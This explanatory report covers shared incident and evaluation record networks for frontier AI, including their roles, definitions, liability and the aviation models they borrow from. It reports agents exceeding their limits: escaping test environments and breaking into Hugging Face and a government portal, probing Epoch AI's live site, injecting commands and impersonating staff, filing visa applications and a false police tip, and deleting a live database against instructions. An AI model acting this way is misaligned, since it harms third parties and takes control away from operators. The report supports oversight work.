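# Shared records of incidents and evaluations for frontier AI: pooling them, keeping them accurate, and paying the evaluators

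## What a shared record network is and why its members would pool records

In a shared record network, organisations that build, use, test or oversee AI systems record failures and test results in a common form and learn from one another's entries. Most of the recent effort concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and especially AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Aviation has long had something similar in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the whole industry can learn from them. AI has only parts of such a network so far. Six large developers have a voluntary agreement to share some safety information, several public databases collect incidents from press reports and disclosures, and governments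 and companies have made several proposals.

Many of those proposals followed the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI software. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The order of events suggests that other developers learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure, although public pressure may have mattered as much. Companies often investigate such failures internally and don't share the lessons. In *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which introduced a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, the Linux Foundation said that no broadly adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence.

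### The parties and the records

A breach in Australia shows most of the roles. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a government portal for health statistics (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, 2026). OpenAI was both the *developer* (the organisation that trained the model) and the *operator* (the organisation running the system when the event happened). The Australian government was the *affected party* (a person or organisation whose systems, data or interests the event touched). A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. If an insurance company had been running the same agent to collect statistics, the insurer would have been both deployer and operator, and OpenAI only the developer.

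OpenAI found the breach in August, while searching 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face intrusion, and told the Australian authorities in September. *Attribution*, which means identifying the system and the operator that carried out an action, therefore came from the operator's own data. An affected party that sees only strange traffic on its website may have no way to identify them itself.

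An *evaluator* tests a model or a developer's safety practices and reports the result. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). They may receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff.

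An organisation's role can change from one event to the next. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, another organisation that evaluates models, for benchmark answers that were not there. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. One evaluator was the operator, another was the affected party, and whoever trained the models was neither, so a form with a single box for "company responsible" would have recorded the incident badly.

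The last party is the *record holder*, the body that receives, stores, checks and passes on records. It might be a government office, an industry association or a non-profit group. A *record* is a structured entry for one incident, near miss or evaluation result.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator had authorised. A *near miss* could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. US federal guidance of October 2026 adds a narrower category, the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model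 found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. Nobody had hacked or tricked the model, which matters because the guidance excludes events whose primary cause is an adversary's instruction.

A network's other records are evaluation results. Each one includes what somebody tested, which version of the model they used, and what the model did. It also has to describe the *harness*, the software around the model in the test (its tools, memory, prompts and limits), because the same model can behave quite differently with different tools.

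### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them by timing, direction, purpose and the people involved. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

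Information sharing is a continuing exchange, in several directions, among parties who hope to prevent trouble. Under the Forum's agreement, in force since March 2025, for example, members tell one another about jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief doesn't describe any of them, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

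Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The information usually goes one way, from company to regulator, and usually because a law requires it. OpenAI filed such a report with EU authorities after the Hugging Face intrusion, but this did not oblige it to tell its competitors anything. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. California officials said the same event fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Other developers may therefore learn nothing through incident reporting, whether or not a report is required.

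Incident response means containing an event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The operator's own technical and legal staff do most of this, often before they understand what happened. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* notes that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026 after tightening security and barring internet access. Those measures were incident response, and they would have been the same if OpenAI had told nobody.

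A shared record network belongs mainly under information sharing, though its records may start as reports to a regulator or notes from a response team. The Forum wants to keep these channels separate because it argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. It would generally leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels, whereas GovAI recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory. The Forum's preference calls for some caution, since its members are the companies that would have to report, but its argument is plausible, since a lawyer who expects a penalty will advise silence. It remains uncertain how much companies would share if nobody required it.

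The Frontier Model Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, according to its workshop slides, which appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum set out plans to try sharing information with developers outside its membership and to make its methods work alongside reporting schemes as they appear.

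### What pooling adds

One reason to pool records is that different parties see different failures. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this argument on 28 October 2026 when he proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures and near misses (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from the research literature that signs of an incident may be scattered among a developer, a cloud provider, a partner company and the makers of an application, so none of them sees everything. It cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people,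 rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Another part of the case is arithmetic. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real system. Suppose that a certain failure occurs once in every 10,000 runs of an agent, and that five developers each make 5,000 runs. Each developer should expect 0.5 occurrences. If the runs are independent, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of seeing the failure at least twice when the expected number is λ:

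P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, the chance is about 9%. If the five developers pool their records, they have 25,000 runs between them, λ rises to 2.5, and the chance rises to about 71%.

The threshold of two matters because engineers can easily dismiss a single strange event as a fluke, whereas a second one lets them compare circumstances. Even without pooling, there is about a 38% chance that at least one of the five sees the failure twice. Pooling nearly doubles that chance, and it also means that all five find out.

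The calculation assumes that all five developers face the same failure, define it in the same way and enter each occurrence once. Poor records break each of these assumptions, and it does not take much:

- If only two of the five developers' systems have the flaw, λ falls to 1 and the chance of a repeat falls to about 26%.
- If differing definitions leave half of the occurrences unrecorded, the chance falls to about 36%. Such differences are real. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also admits events that nearly caused harm.
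- If the operator and the affected party each file a record of every event and nobody matches them, the pool will show two entries whenever the failure has happened even once. The chance of an apparent repeat rises to about 92%, and in roughly one pool in five the "repeat" will be a single event counted twice.

Duplicates are common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records of agent failures and vulnerabilities from public sources and found that 115 were duplicates.

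Another limitation of their registry is that it records failures but not how many runs went without one, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Any network would have the same problem unless it planned ahead. The five developers in the example can learn from their incident records alone that a failure has recurred, but to learn that it happens once in 10,000 runs, they would also have to share how many runs they made.

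### Joining incidents to evaluation results

A network that holds both incident and evaluation records lets investigators check whether an evaluation had predicted an incident, which they couldn't learn from either kind of record alone. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. If an earlier test had found the same behaviour, investigators would want to know who received the result and what they did about it. If evaluators had tested for the behaviour and missed it, the test may be at fault, perhaps because its harness gave the agent fewer permissions than the customer did. If nobody had tested for it, evaluators would know to write a new test. Comparing the records may also show that some behaviour that looks alarming in a test rarely leads to harm in use.

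Matching incidents to evaluations depends on routine details such as version numbers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports name the exact versions of the model and the system and link to any published documentation. Developers would keep their evaluation methods and results, along with a log of changes to each version, and give these to investigators on request. Without the version number, an investigator cannot tell whether a reassuring test result applied to the system that failed.

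As of November 2026, no working network appears to join incident records with evaluation records routinely. Kumar and colleagues have come closest, with a single comparison between the 487 records in their registry and InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent retrieves. But 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. In one reported case, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. Because every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, a good score on it would have been no evidence about that risk.

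This is a useful small-scale demonstration. The omission is unsurprising because InjecAgent's makers built it to test hidden instructions. The comparison matches categories of failure rather than matching a particular incident with an earlier test of the same model. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Other projects have some parts of a shared record network. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has used one basic format for both language model evaluations and incidents, and can now import results from two testing tools, Inspect AI and garak. It groups individual reports under broader vulnerability records, which would be a natural place to link tests to incidents, but its 2026 release had not yet added any new vulnerability records. Governments and AI companies endorsed a declaration in November 2026 that promises work on a public repository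 of risk assessments in a standard format, and early warning of serious cyber and control incidents. The declaration is non-binding, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes a law professor who expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

### Three tests for a network

A shared record network depends on companies reporting their incidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, companies often disclosed other agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 12 November 2026, the US task force was still working on national standards for developers' incident reports.

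The reports must also be accurate, or different incidents will look like repeats and real repeats will be missed. The people who write them must be free to say what they found. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and when the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to another developer. Evaluators face a different pressure. The four firms now working with OpenAI depend on it for the access that makes their findings worth reading.

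## Deciding who joins, who holds the records and what protects those who report

Whether a company reports an incident depends partly on who will read the report. Engineers at another firm could use it to fix the same flaw, but a regulator could use it to open an investigation, and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite it in court. The founders of a network therefore have to decide who can join and who will hold the records before they can expect many reports.

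Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example has an agent that runs on another company's model, and the agent breaks into the government's health statistics portal. A network can have one of four main structures, and a different set of people would learn about the break-in under each.

| Structure | Who reads the full report | What everyone else learns | Main example, early December 2026 |
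|---|---|---|---|
| Closed club of developers | The member companies | Whatever the club publishes | Frontier Model Forum agreement, in force |
| Industry exchange with a neutral host | The exchange's analysts | Warnings to affected parties, general recommendations | Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft |
| Government centre | Officials and any companies they admit | Official advisories | US AI-ISAC, apparently still a plan |
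| Federation of databases | Whichever database received it | Entries that the databases publish or exchange | None, although the AI Incident Database hoped to start one |

### Who would learn about the break-in

In a closed club, the developer could tell its competitors about the break-in without telling the insurer or the government. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement works this way. *FMF Information Sharing* lists the agreement's three categories as vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", the last of which includes offensive hacking and acting autonomously. The break-in could therefore count as evidence of a worrying capability. But the agreement has no category for incidents, so an agent's ordinary blunder might not be covered.

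A small membership does have an advantage, because members can share working jailbreaks that help defenders but would be dangerous if published. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. Its planned pilot with non-members would start with other frontier developers, so deployers and affected parties would still be excluded. As of June 2026, the Forum had not announced the pilot's start in its updates.

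SAFE would be open to the insurer as well as the developer. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed on 27 July 2026, published the draft a week later through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, and one of these companies had recently been an affected party. Deployers, developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could join, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Members would agree to report certain events, including unauthorised access like the insurer's, and SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies.

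The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. It presents SAFE as a way of sharing learning rather than as enforcement. Any duty to report would bind only the companies that chose to join, and it is unclear what would happen to a member that ignored it.

The alliance had more than 120 members in August. They included Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members, although their agents had caused the break-ins that preceded the proposal. Without those two companies, SAFE could still receive reports from deployers and affected parties, but it would lack the logs that often settle attribution. Joining the alliance doesn't commit a company to SAFE, because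 there is no final text to sign. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments on 2 September 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

A government centre could admit all of these parties and combine their reports with intelligence that companies don't have. The US government already runs a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. It sits under the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and sends confirmed flaws to the companies that can fix them, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. AI developers and providers of essential services take part voluntarily. The insurer's break-in would fall within Gold Eagle's scope only if the agent had got in through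 a software flaw.

The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, would come closer to a record network. Many US industries have such a centre, where companies warn one another about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for threats to AI security, under the Department of Homeland Security, but it does not appear to have opened. A private body with the same name opened in October 2025, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). For now, companies can share AI-related cyber incidents with federal agencies under a voluntary playbook from January 2025. According to Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes For More Information Sharing*, the playbook uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share information.

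Governments can also pool information with one another. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, have an international network, though it does not appear to keep a shared incident record. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, discusses who should be a member. One option is a small core with permanent places, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places. China's membership is a difficult question because China matters greatly to frontier development, but the United States and its allies might not want it to join.

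Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a separate arrangement. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on advanced AI and an incident channel, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Each government would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own country's models. On 12 November they were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China that month, but the understanding US officials publicised afterwards concerned human control of military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

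Even with a finished channel, each government could share only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in both countries do not yet give their governments the necessary information. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The Chinese government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Funding is also short. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute.

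In a federation, the insurer might report to an industry database and the government to a public one, and the two would exchange entries in a common format, so nobody has to agree on a single record holder. Other industries have made this work. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a US directory of dam failures that draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. They also cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91% of them reached the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already submitted. Duplicate reports like these can distort a count, but a record holder that matches them can use the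 added details to improve the record.

### Why companies hold back

The AI Incident Database was meant to be one part of such a federation. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began the work in 2018 and expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says this has not happened and mainly blames liability.

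Under tort law, which covers most civil claims for injury, a claimant has to establish that harm occurred. An incident record documents harm, and is often written by the people who understand it best. In a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process known as discovery, so a frank account of what went wrong may end up with the plaintiff. McGregor thinks this danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, and plaintiffs have also brought product liability claims against OpenAI. Many companies therefore collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

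McGregor thinks governments have held back for a related reason. A public collection of harms could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, so it meets political resistance. Security flaws are easier to collect, because governments have coordinated lists of them for decades and most people accept that this helps everyone. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden their collections later.

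His explanation is plausible, and he has spent eight years asking companies and governments to take part. But he doesn't say how many companies declined because of liability, and others may have stayed out because of cost or indifference. He also suggests that companies use in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make each company's products safer, but a company that shows its lawyers' analysis to outsiders may lose legal privilege over it, so the lessons may never reach a shared pool.

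Competition law is another reason for companies to be cautious. Authorities worry when competitors exchange information about prices or future products, and an incident report may reveal that a company has delayed a launch or changed a product's design. If several developers then delayed their models together, they might have to prove they had not agreed to stop competing. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep its exchanges within antitrust law. An open exchange with more than a hundred members would need similar rules and more people to apply them.

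Sharing records can also hurt a company's reputation. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will probably find more incidents than one that barely looks, so it will appear more dangerous in a public list. Individual employees worry about reporting too. Wei and Heim report that a main reason people do not file reports is fear of being identified and then facing reprisals or damage to their reputation. These fears persist even in anonymous systems.

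### What aviation offers a reporter

Aviation has reduced some of these fears for pilots. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes clipping the corner of a restricted area of airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous on another day, so he reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

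Three protections made this a reasonable thing to do:

- **A separate record holder.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can punish them, but NASA runs ASRS and has no power over them.
- **Removal of identities.** NASA takes out details that would identify the reporter. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement.
- **Limited immunity.** A pilot who files promptly gets some protection from punishment for an inadvertent violation. This matters most when the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way.

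The individual reports are confidential, but NASA publishes a database and safety bulletins that any pilot can read. ASRS has received over two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed information that no other source had. The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but weaker evidence of how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because aviation adopted many other safety measures over the same decades.

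NASA's involvement alone does not explain ASRS's success. US railways copied the model with a Confidential Close Call Reporting System, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. That is a poor result, although the number of companies doesn't show what share of railway workers the programme covered. Wei and Heim attribute the programme's failure to a lack of support from companies, and point out that the FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS.

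SAFE's supporters cite ASRS as their model, but the draft has only some of ASRS's protections. SAFE would have a somewhat separate record holder, since no single company would control it. Accascina objects that SAFE's participants would be organisations close to the leading AI markets and that no international public institution has a role. He compares this arrangement with the private body that began coordinating internet names after 1998 and took nearly twenty years to settle its international standing. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, which would be a modest change to the draft. He does not want the United Nations to run SAFE or read confidential reports.

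The larger gap is immunity for companies that report incidents. Axios reported that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning legal limits on the lawsuits and fines a company can face over what it discloses. Only legislators and public authorities can set such limits, so a private alliance could not offer a safe harbour by itself. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of security teams, which are used to exchanging warnings about attackers, but a company's lawyers may make the final decision on whether to report that its own agent attacked somebody else.

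Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a few technical details could identify one. The exact model version identifies the developer, but investigators need it to match an incident to earlier tests. A record holder could keep the full record for its own analysts and publish a copy without those details. Members would then have to trust the record holder's staff and security as much as pilots trust NASA's.

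Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised a more basic problem. Air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents that way. Immunity gives people more reason to report if they expect to be caught anyway. Flores also doubted that legislators would offer immunity to AI companies after a summer in which agents had escaped. Accascina conceded the point but replied that a common system of record would be better than none. The objection is strong, and it suggests that safe harbour would work best alongside independent detection, such as monitoring by cloud providers or embedded evaluators with access to the logs.

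SAFE also borrows from a different part of aviation. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder because it can capture everything the agent does. ASRS relies on people's written accounts, whereas flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB has no regulatory power and lets outside parties join its investigations, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A bill before Congress would create a similar National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Companies might still face lawsuits that used other evidence of the same event.

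### Whether US cybersecurity law already protects reporters

American companies have one legal protection for sharing information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It supports voluntary exchanges of cyber threat indicators (technical signs of an attack) and defensive measures, both among companies and with the federal government. The Act includes liability protections as an incentive, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. CNA reported that it also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

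The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Congress had already postponed the original expiry date of September 2025. The House of Representatives passed an extension to 2035 as Section 1706 of its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long extension has met resistance in the Senate, where Rand Paul, chair of the Homeland Security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech.

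The defence bill was also late. A vote to begin Senate debate on it failed in July. On 3 December the Senate majority leader started the procedure for a combined bill on government funding and possibly defence (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The parties were still negotiating, and he said the text might appear that weekend.

Even if Congress renews the Act, it will probably cover only some AI incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used methods and left traces that look like ordinary threat indicators, which a company could plausibly share under the Act. But there may be no attack to describe when a coding agent deletes its own user's database, or in the case of the model that filed visa applications on the State Department's website. In both types of case, other developers would most like to know why the agent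 acted as it did, which is an explanation of the company's own failure rather than a sign of somebody else's attack.

The House bill would define AI in law, but a definition alone would not protect reports about AI failures. In November the US task force on AI discussed how operators of critical infrastructure might report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Its members have not announced an equivalent protection for developers that report their own agents.

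### Compulsory and voluntary reporting

If companies have good reasons to stay silent, a government could require them to report. Wei and Heim examine this choice in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They selected industries with well-established reporting systems, so the comparison is better evidence of how such systems work than of how often they succeed.

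One argument for requiring companies to report is that mandatory reports can supply most of a database. An analysis estimated that manufacturers, who must report by law, submit 90% of the reports in a central US database for medical products. Mandatory reporting may also change how companies behave. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have deterred careless security, though the fall in complaints does not prove it.

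Features of the AI industry strengthen this case. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. A close relationship between companies and their regulator has helped aviation, but in AI it might let the companies shape the regulator's decisions. The pool would be almost empty if AI developers responded to a voluntary scheme as most railway companies did.

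The case for voluntary reporting rests largely on near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A government would struggle to enforce a duty to report near misses, because they may injure no one, damage nothing and have no witnesses outside the company. Reporting therefore depends on the willingness of the person who noticed the near miss, and the threat of a fine makes that person less willing to speak.

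For this reason, Wei and Heim find that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. Regulators usually receive the compulsory reports because they can act on them, while voluntary systems run by non-regulators tend to avoid punishment. A regulator may also prefer not to invite reports that make its own supervision look poor. Aviation separates the two functions. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, while aviation workers can report other problems through at least eight voluntary programmes.

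A similar division would suit AI. Operators would have to report serious harm, perhaps with a short first notice and details later, and a separate body would receive reports of near misses under legal protection. GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory may be compatible with this. Wei and Heim accept that such reporting can be mandatory, provided that nobody suffers for reporting an event that caused no harm. The government could then punish companies for hiding a near miss rather than for having one, although it would still need a way to discover what they had hidden.

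A reporting duty on developers alone would miss many events. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. People who have trouble with an AI agent will probably complain first to the company that sold them the service. The insurer in the earlier example would hear about a problem from its customers long before the developer heard about it.

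The wording of a duty to report affects how much companies disclose. US car safety rules were once unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Wei and Heim describe how some manufacturers denied that a defect concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

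## Deciding what to report and writing the incident record

AI reporting schemes could leave gaps like the encryption exemption because they define reportable incidents differently. US federal agencies look for agents that exceed their operators' limits. SAFE mainly covers intrusions into other people's systems and data, while the OECD looks for harm. A company that carefully follows one definition may therefore overlook an event that clearly meets another.

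### What counts as a reportable event

The federal definition comes from ten voluntary practices that NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) issued on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the agencies' examples from outside computer security, including moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions without authorisation.

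The agent's actions must be "significant" and "uninstructed", meaning neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. The limits it broke can be implicit, so the operator need not have forbidden the exact action. The agencies also define a control near miss, which must have created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

The exclusion of attackers' instructions covers prompt injection, in which an agent obeys a command hidden in, for example, a web page. This makes engineering sense, because blocking hidden instructions is a different job from stopping an agent that exceeds its orders unprompted. But investigators often establish the cause last, long after a company has to decide whether to report. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga also objects that the guidance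 addresses organisations that train and test agents rather than the outsiders whose systems those agents reach. By the author's count, about half of the incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party.

SAFE's draft defines incidents from the outside party's point of view. According to Axios, members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also have to report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company would have to report an event even if it believed the target was simulated.

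In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, a template of 29 criteria that governments and databases can adopt. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard".

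Three real events show how much the choice of definition matters:

- In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests in which they were supposed to attack only practice targets.
- On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, its instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip.
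- A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. This case appears in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

The table applies each definition to the public facts.

| Event | Federal control incident? | Reportable under SAFE's draft? | OECD category |
|---|---|---|---|
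| Break-ins during tests | Probably, since the models went beyond the intended targets | Yes, even if the models took the targets for simulations | Incident if the break-ins caused harm, otherwise hazard |
| False police tip | Arguable, since the contact was unauthorised but perhaps not "significant" | Apparently not, unless it counts as a near miss | Hazard at most, since no investigator received it |
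| Espionage with Claude Code | No, because people directed it | Yes, where an intrusion succeeded | Incident, where the intrusions caused harm |

The break-ins might be the only events that qualify under every definition. A company using SAFE's list might leave out the police tip, and one using the federal definition might leave out the espionage. A shared network could accept any event that meets at least one definition and ask the reporter to mark which ones it meets. Analysts could then count control incidents separately without losing the rest. However, the record holder would have more reports to process, and people would still classify some events differently.

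NIST may adopt a broader scheme. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a two-part update to its main guide on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm.

### How well reporting triggers work

Authorities need a definition of which events belong in a pool, and they also need triggers, which are rules for deciding which events deserve urgent attention. Gomez and colleagues built a flowchart of eight criteria from existing AI rules and from practice in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. It sorts incidents into "escalate" (calling for international coordination), "alert" (calling for support or information sharing) and "discard".

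Assessors using the flowchart first exclude events that AI did not help cause. They escalate an event immediately if AI helped with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were stolen, or if a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody has yet been harmed. For other events, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judge them as a group. They then rate the severity, with level 4 meaning severe and level 5 catastrophic, and ask whether the harm crosses borders or cannot be reversed. A final criterion covers near misses.

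For each of ten documented incidents, the researchers asked whether the flowchart would have triggered escalation, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. The result was escalate for five incidents, alert for two and discard for three.

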